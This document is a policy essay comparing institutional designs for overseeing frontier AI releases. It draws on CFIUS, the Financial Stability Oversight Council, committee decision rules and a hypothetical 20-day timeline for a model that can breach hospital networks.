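Most companies do not have to notify CFIUS of a deal, but many do so anyway because the committee generally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared. If it was never notified, it can examine the deal years later, and the president can order the buyer to sell. This is a clever way to get information without a general duty to report, but copying it in full for AI would be dangerous because testers might discover a serious capability months after clearing a model. A safer version would protect the developer from fines but let the government restrict the model if new evidence appeared.

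The time limits are less strict than they seem, because companies that are running out of time can withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the clock. The committee sometimes prefers this to a rushed refusal. Nippon Steel and US Steel refiled in 2024 during the review of Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion bid. That December the committee told President Joe Biden that it could not reach a consensus, and he blocked the takeover on 3 January 2025. Five months later, President Donald Trump allowed it on conditions that gave the government a "golden share" with a say in some of US Steel's decisions.

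The two presidents judged essentially the same takeover, although the conditions had changed. A disciplined process gave each of them analysis and a deadline, but the decision still wasn't a technical one. The same would be true of a president deciding whether to release a model.

Courts have a small role. In 2012 Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but the court would not second-guess the president's judgement about national security. An AI developer could expect similar treatment if the government blocked its model on the basis of a classified test.

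### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after a financial crisis in which regulators had each watched their own firms without anyone watching the whole system. Its ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary (the chair), the heads of eight financial regulators, and an independent insurance expert. Five others, including state officials, attend without a vote.

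The council's most important power is to designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, for stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's failure or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, which is seven votes when all ten seats are filled. The company can ask for a hearing first and challenge the decision in court afterwards.

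The procedure resembles the designation of covered frontier models, with two large differences. The NSA Director alone designates a model, while the council needs broad agreement to designate a company. The developer of a designated model receives an invitation, while a designated company has to obey the Federal Reserve's stricter rules.

The council designated four companies between 2013 and 2014. The last was the insurer MetLife, designated in December 2014, about 17 months after it learned that it had reached the final stage of the examination. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation because the council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into difficulty, as the council's own guidance appeared to require, and had ignored the cost to the company. By the end of 2018 the council had removed the other three designations, two of them under Trump.

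These cases are a warning to anyone who wants to copy the council for AI. A model may be obsolete after 17 months. The cases also suggest that a body should write its criteria carefully, because a judge may hold it to them. But the designations may have done some good. One of the four companies, GE Capital, sold most of its business and became much less of a risk, so the council had a good reason to release it.

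The council's more modest power to recommend stricter rules for a risky activity may suit AI better. The regulator concerned must adopt the rules or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission was too divided to reform money market funds, which investors had fled during the crisis. The council published draft recommendations that November, and the commission adopted its own reforms in 2014. Other pressures contributed, so the council's influence is hard to judge. But with a similar power, an AI committee could, for example, ask a health department why it had not acted on a warning about hospital networks, without taking over the department's job.

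The council also has a research arm, the Office of Financial Research. Its director serves a six-year term, can demand data from financial companies and must testify to Congress every year. No other official may require the director to get that testimony approved first. A levy on large financial companies funds the office.

An AI testing centre with those four protections would be in a much stronger position than CAISI, but the protections have limits. In 2018 the Treasury cut the staff of the research office, which is part of the department, by about a third without any change in the law. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss most of the council's voting members, so the two-thirds rule protects companies and experts less than it did in 2010.

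### Chair, members and staff

A head of government who chairs an AI body can settle disputes between departments immediately but has little time for the role. A minister has more time but has a department to defend. An independent chair, such as a scientist or a retired judge, can be impartial, but ministers don't have to follow their instructions. Andy Burnham chose to chair Britain's committee himself, and Trump chose an agency head.

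The Treasury chairs both American committees described above, even though the security departments care more about many foreign takeovers. This can be an advantage, because a chair who generally welcomes investment has to hear from those who are suspicious of it. An AI committee could likewise have a chair responsible for growth and a deputy responsible for security. If the head of government chairs the committee, a deputy could run the routine meetings, but departments that lose there may wait to raise the matter again when the leader returns.

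A committee also has to choose between a small group that can decide quickly and a large one that includes everyone. Scharpf and Mohr's simulations support a small leading group that seeks the others' consent. Which departments belong on the committee depends on which dangers it covers. Theo Bearman argues in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) that the American scheme should consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and a model's ability to automate AI research, as well as cyberattacks. A committee that accepted his advice would need health officials and the Energy Department's laboratories.

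Technical staff could attend without a vote, as the director of the financial research office does, so that they could correct a minister's misunderstanding without becoming responsible for the policy. Companies and campaigners could give evidence but leave before the discussion. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the American task force is to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, which it can do without giving them seats.

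The cheapest option is to house the secretariat in the chair's own department, but officials there may shape papers to suit the chair. A separate office with its own experts can challenge departments, though it costs more and may duplicate what the testers already do. A third option is to borrow staff from member agencies. They know how their agencies work, but may hesitate to challenge them because they will want to resume their careers there.

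Permanent staff may not be enough in a crisis. Joe O'Brien, also writing for the institute, proposes a reserve corps of experts who already have security clearances. Clearance can take months, so clearing experts in advance is much better than starting to look for them after an attack. The reservists would need regular exercises. Many would probably work for AI companies, whose models might have caused the emergency. Bearman would let qualified outside evaluators test models too, because government testers may not keep up with new releases. Burnham has made the shortage of testers worse by offering AISI's expertise to other countries, as 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* records.

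### Legal basis and money

A statute can make it harder for the next leader to abolish or weaken a committee, and it can give the committee powers over companies. But a statute takes time to pass, and the technology it describes may have changed by the time it comes into force. Legislators could reduce this risk by putting the committee's duties in the Act and leaving technical thresholds to rules that officials can revise.

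The main obstacle to a statute in Washington is political. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports support in both parties for a compulsory risk-management framework for frontier developers. But it describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because Trump can veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A bill that only gave the existing task force a permanent staff and reporting duties might be easier to pass than one that blocked models, but it might also use up the political interest that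 a stronger bill needs.

A statute could also meet part of the Cato Institute's concern by listing the only grounds on which the government may block a model.

Control over money gives a committee influence even when it has few legal powers. A frontier AI committee could have no say over budgets, which would avoid fights with finance ministries but leave it dependent on goodwill. It could certify departments' budget requests, as the US Office of National Drug Control Policy does. Or it could hold a common fund and pay the department that does the work. A common fund is useful when, for example, a testing agency bears the cost of a project that benefits hospitals. But departments will compete for the fund and may stop spending their own money on AI safety.

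A levy on developers would make the testers less dependent on annual budgets. It would also give companies a reason to demand a say in the testing they pay for. If one or two developers paid most of the levy, they could put the testers' salaries at risk by threatening to leave the country.

### Decision rules, deadlines and emergencies

CFIUS works by consensus and passes disagreements to the president, the financial council votes, and a British cabinet committee relies on its chair to sum up. The choice of decision rule matters because some rules can lead a body to miss real dangers, while others can lead it to act on false alarms.

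Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten members decide whether to ask for a delay. If a danger is real, each has an 80% chance of supporting the delay. If testers have exaggerated the danger, each still has a 40% chance. Assuming that members decide independently, the chance that the committee asks for a delay is:

| Rule | Real danger | Exaggerated danger |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must agree | 11% | 0.01% |
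| Seven must agree, including the chair | 73% | 4% |
| Six must agree | 97% | 17% |

A committee that required unanimity would miss a real danger almost nine times in ten. One that required a simple majority would rarely miss it, but would cause one unnecessary delay for every six exaggerated warnings. These figures are only illustrative because real members influence each other, but they show why a consensus rule needs someone above the committee to break a deadlock. A committee could also require fewer votes for a short delay, which does little harm, than for a long one.

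A deadline also needs a default outcome in case no decision has been made by then. Allowing the model to go on sale is the better default when most models are harmless, but keeping it off the market is better when a mistake would be irreversible, as with a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download.

Experts disagree about the right length. Bearman thinks the American scheme's 30 days may be too short, because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. If a developer's models were six months apart, 90 days would be about half the interval. That is a long delay for a routine model, so a government might apply the longer wait only after a test produces worrying results.

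Even a short ordinary procedure will be too slow in an emergency. One option is to let the chair act alone and have the committee confirm or cancel the order within a few days. Another is to let the head of the technical agency impose a short hold. The chair is more accountable but may be unavailable. The technical head will understand the danger sooner but may pay too little attention to the downsides of stopping.

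The financial council has a useful procedure for this. By the same two-thirds vote, it can skip the usual notice and hearing before designating a company, but it must tell the company within 24 hours. The company then has ten days to request a hearing, which the council must hold within 15 days of the request. This lets the government act first but requires it to defend its action within weeks. An AI body would need a faster vote, perhaps by telephone among three members.

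### Published advice, recorded dissent and scrutiny

Publishing technical advice immediately best lets the public check what politicians did with it, but it can help attackers and may make experts cautious about what they write. Publishing after a fixed delay allows time to fix problems first. If ministers decide case by case whether to publish, they can protect secrets, but they can also hide embarrassing advice. Burnham asked AISI to publish its November letter, but he does not have to do the same with the next one.

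Brianna Rosen wants the American scheme for covered models to balance transparency and congressional oversight against national security. The Commons business committee says that companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits and on what evidence. Publishing this information after a fixed delay, with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker, could satisfy both. Someone other than the minister whose decision is in question should apply the exception.

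Recorded dissent makes it harder for a government to present a united position. If CFIUS cannot agree on a recommendation, its report to the president sets out the members' different views, but the public does not see it. The financial council is more open. Roy Woodall, its independent insurance expert, voted against designating the insurers MetLife and Prudential and published his reasons. Officials may prefer to keep disagreements private because a company that goes to court can quote such a dissent. But a dissent can also show a leader where the evidence is weakest.

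Collective responsibility does not cover AISI's directors, so Britain's committee could let them attach a note to any decision they think misrepresents the evidence. The note would record a disagreement about facts, and ministers would still decide the policy.

The financial council has a stronger device, a statement to Congress that each voting member must sign every year. In it, the member either affirms that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability or explains what more they should do. An AI version would make it harder for an official to claim after a disaster that they had always been worried. Many members would probably sign the reassuring version out of habit, but a signed false reassurance would still be useful to investigators.

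Legislatures can create a specialist committee or leave scrutiny to their existing committees, which know their subjects but may each see only part of the problem. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint congressional committee on AI before he lost a leadership election to Chuck Schumer. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Legislators, like departments, evidently have trouble sharing responsibility for AI.

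Britain's two parliamentary inquiries show the advantage of several committees. One started from human rights and the other from business, and they proposed different regulators. Both committees will find it harder to examine classified tests. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already hear secret evidence about the intelligence agencies, could examine them, but Parliament would have to extend its remit to AISI.

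### A hypothetical case: 20 days before release

Suppose a government agency tests a new model and finds that it can break into most hospital networks without human help. The developer disputes the finding, says its safeguards will stop criminals from using the capability, and plans to release the model in 20 days. Hospitals would need 25 days to fix the weakness the model exploits.

The country could have one of three bodies. The first is a committee chaired by the prime minister, which can bind departments but not companies. The second is an advisory task force that reports to the head of government. The third is an independent regulator that can order a 30-day hold and extend it after a hearing. The table covers the case where everyone is competent and acts in good faith.

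| Day | Prime minister's committee | Advisory task force | Independent regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency tells the developer and the secretariat. | The agency tells the developer and its own department. | The agency tells the developer and the regulator. |
| 2 | Officials find out which hospitals are vulnerable. | Lawyers decide who may read the finding. | The regulator orders a hold, which will end on day 32. |
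| 5 | Ministers order repairs. The prime minister asks the developer to wait. | All members receive a version they may read. | The developer asks for a hearing. |
| 9 | The agency tests the developer's improved safeguards. | Members meet but disagree about a delay. | The agency tests the improved safeguards. |
| 13 | Ministers hear that the safeguards are still inadequate and repeat the request. | The head of government reads both views, orders repairs and asks the developer to wait. | The regulator hears the developer and confirms the hold. |
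| 18 | The developer gives its answer. | The developer gives its answer. | A judge hears the developer's appeal. |
| 20 | The developer decides whether to release the model. | The developer decides whether to release the model. | The model stays off the market unless the judge has lifted the hold. |

If the developer refuses to wait, hospitals are exposed for ten days under the prime minister's committee, because repairs start on day 5 and finish on day 30. Under the task force, repairs start on day 13 and finish on day 38, so hospitals are exposed for 18 days.

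The regulator prevents this exposure only if it also talks to the health department. If repairs start on day 2, they finish on day 27, five days before the hold ends. But if the regulator keeps the finding confidential until the hearing on day 13, repairs finish on day 38, and the regulator must extend the hold by at least six days. A regulator used to dealing with companies could easily forget to tell the hospitals. Even if it remembers, someone has to pay for the repairs, and Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that many hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams.

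Each body can fail in other ways. The prime minister may be abroad on day 5, or may have promised that the model will bring jobs. Ministers could then decide in private not to ask for a delay, and the public might never learn that the agency had recommended one. The task force could lose a week if the lawyers take too long over classification, and the head of government's staff could decide that a technical dispute is not worth the leader's time. The task force could also do better than the table shows if one of its members had a relevant legal power, such as export controls.

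The regulator could order a hold because of a faulty test, which would delay a useful model and make the next warning less credible. It could also lose in court if the Act defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly. A foreign developer may release the model in its own country on day 20. Criminals there could then use it to attack the hospitals before day 27, while the hospitals' security staff still had no legal access to it.

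All three bodies also start from the release date. On day 0 this developer's staff may already have been running the model for months, with internet access, and a hold on release alone would let them continue. O'Brien wants American officials to assess companies' internal models as well.
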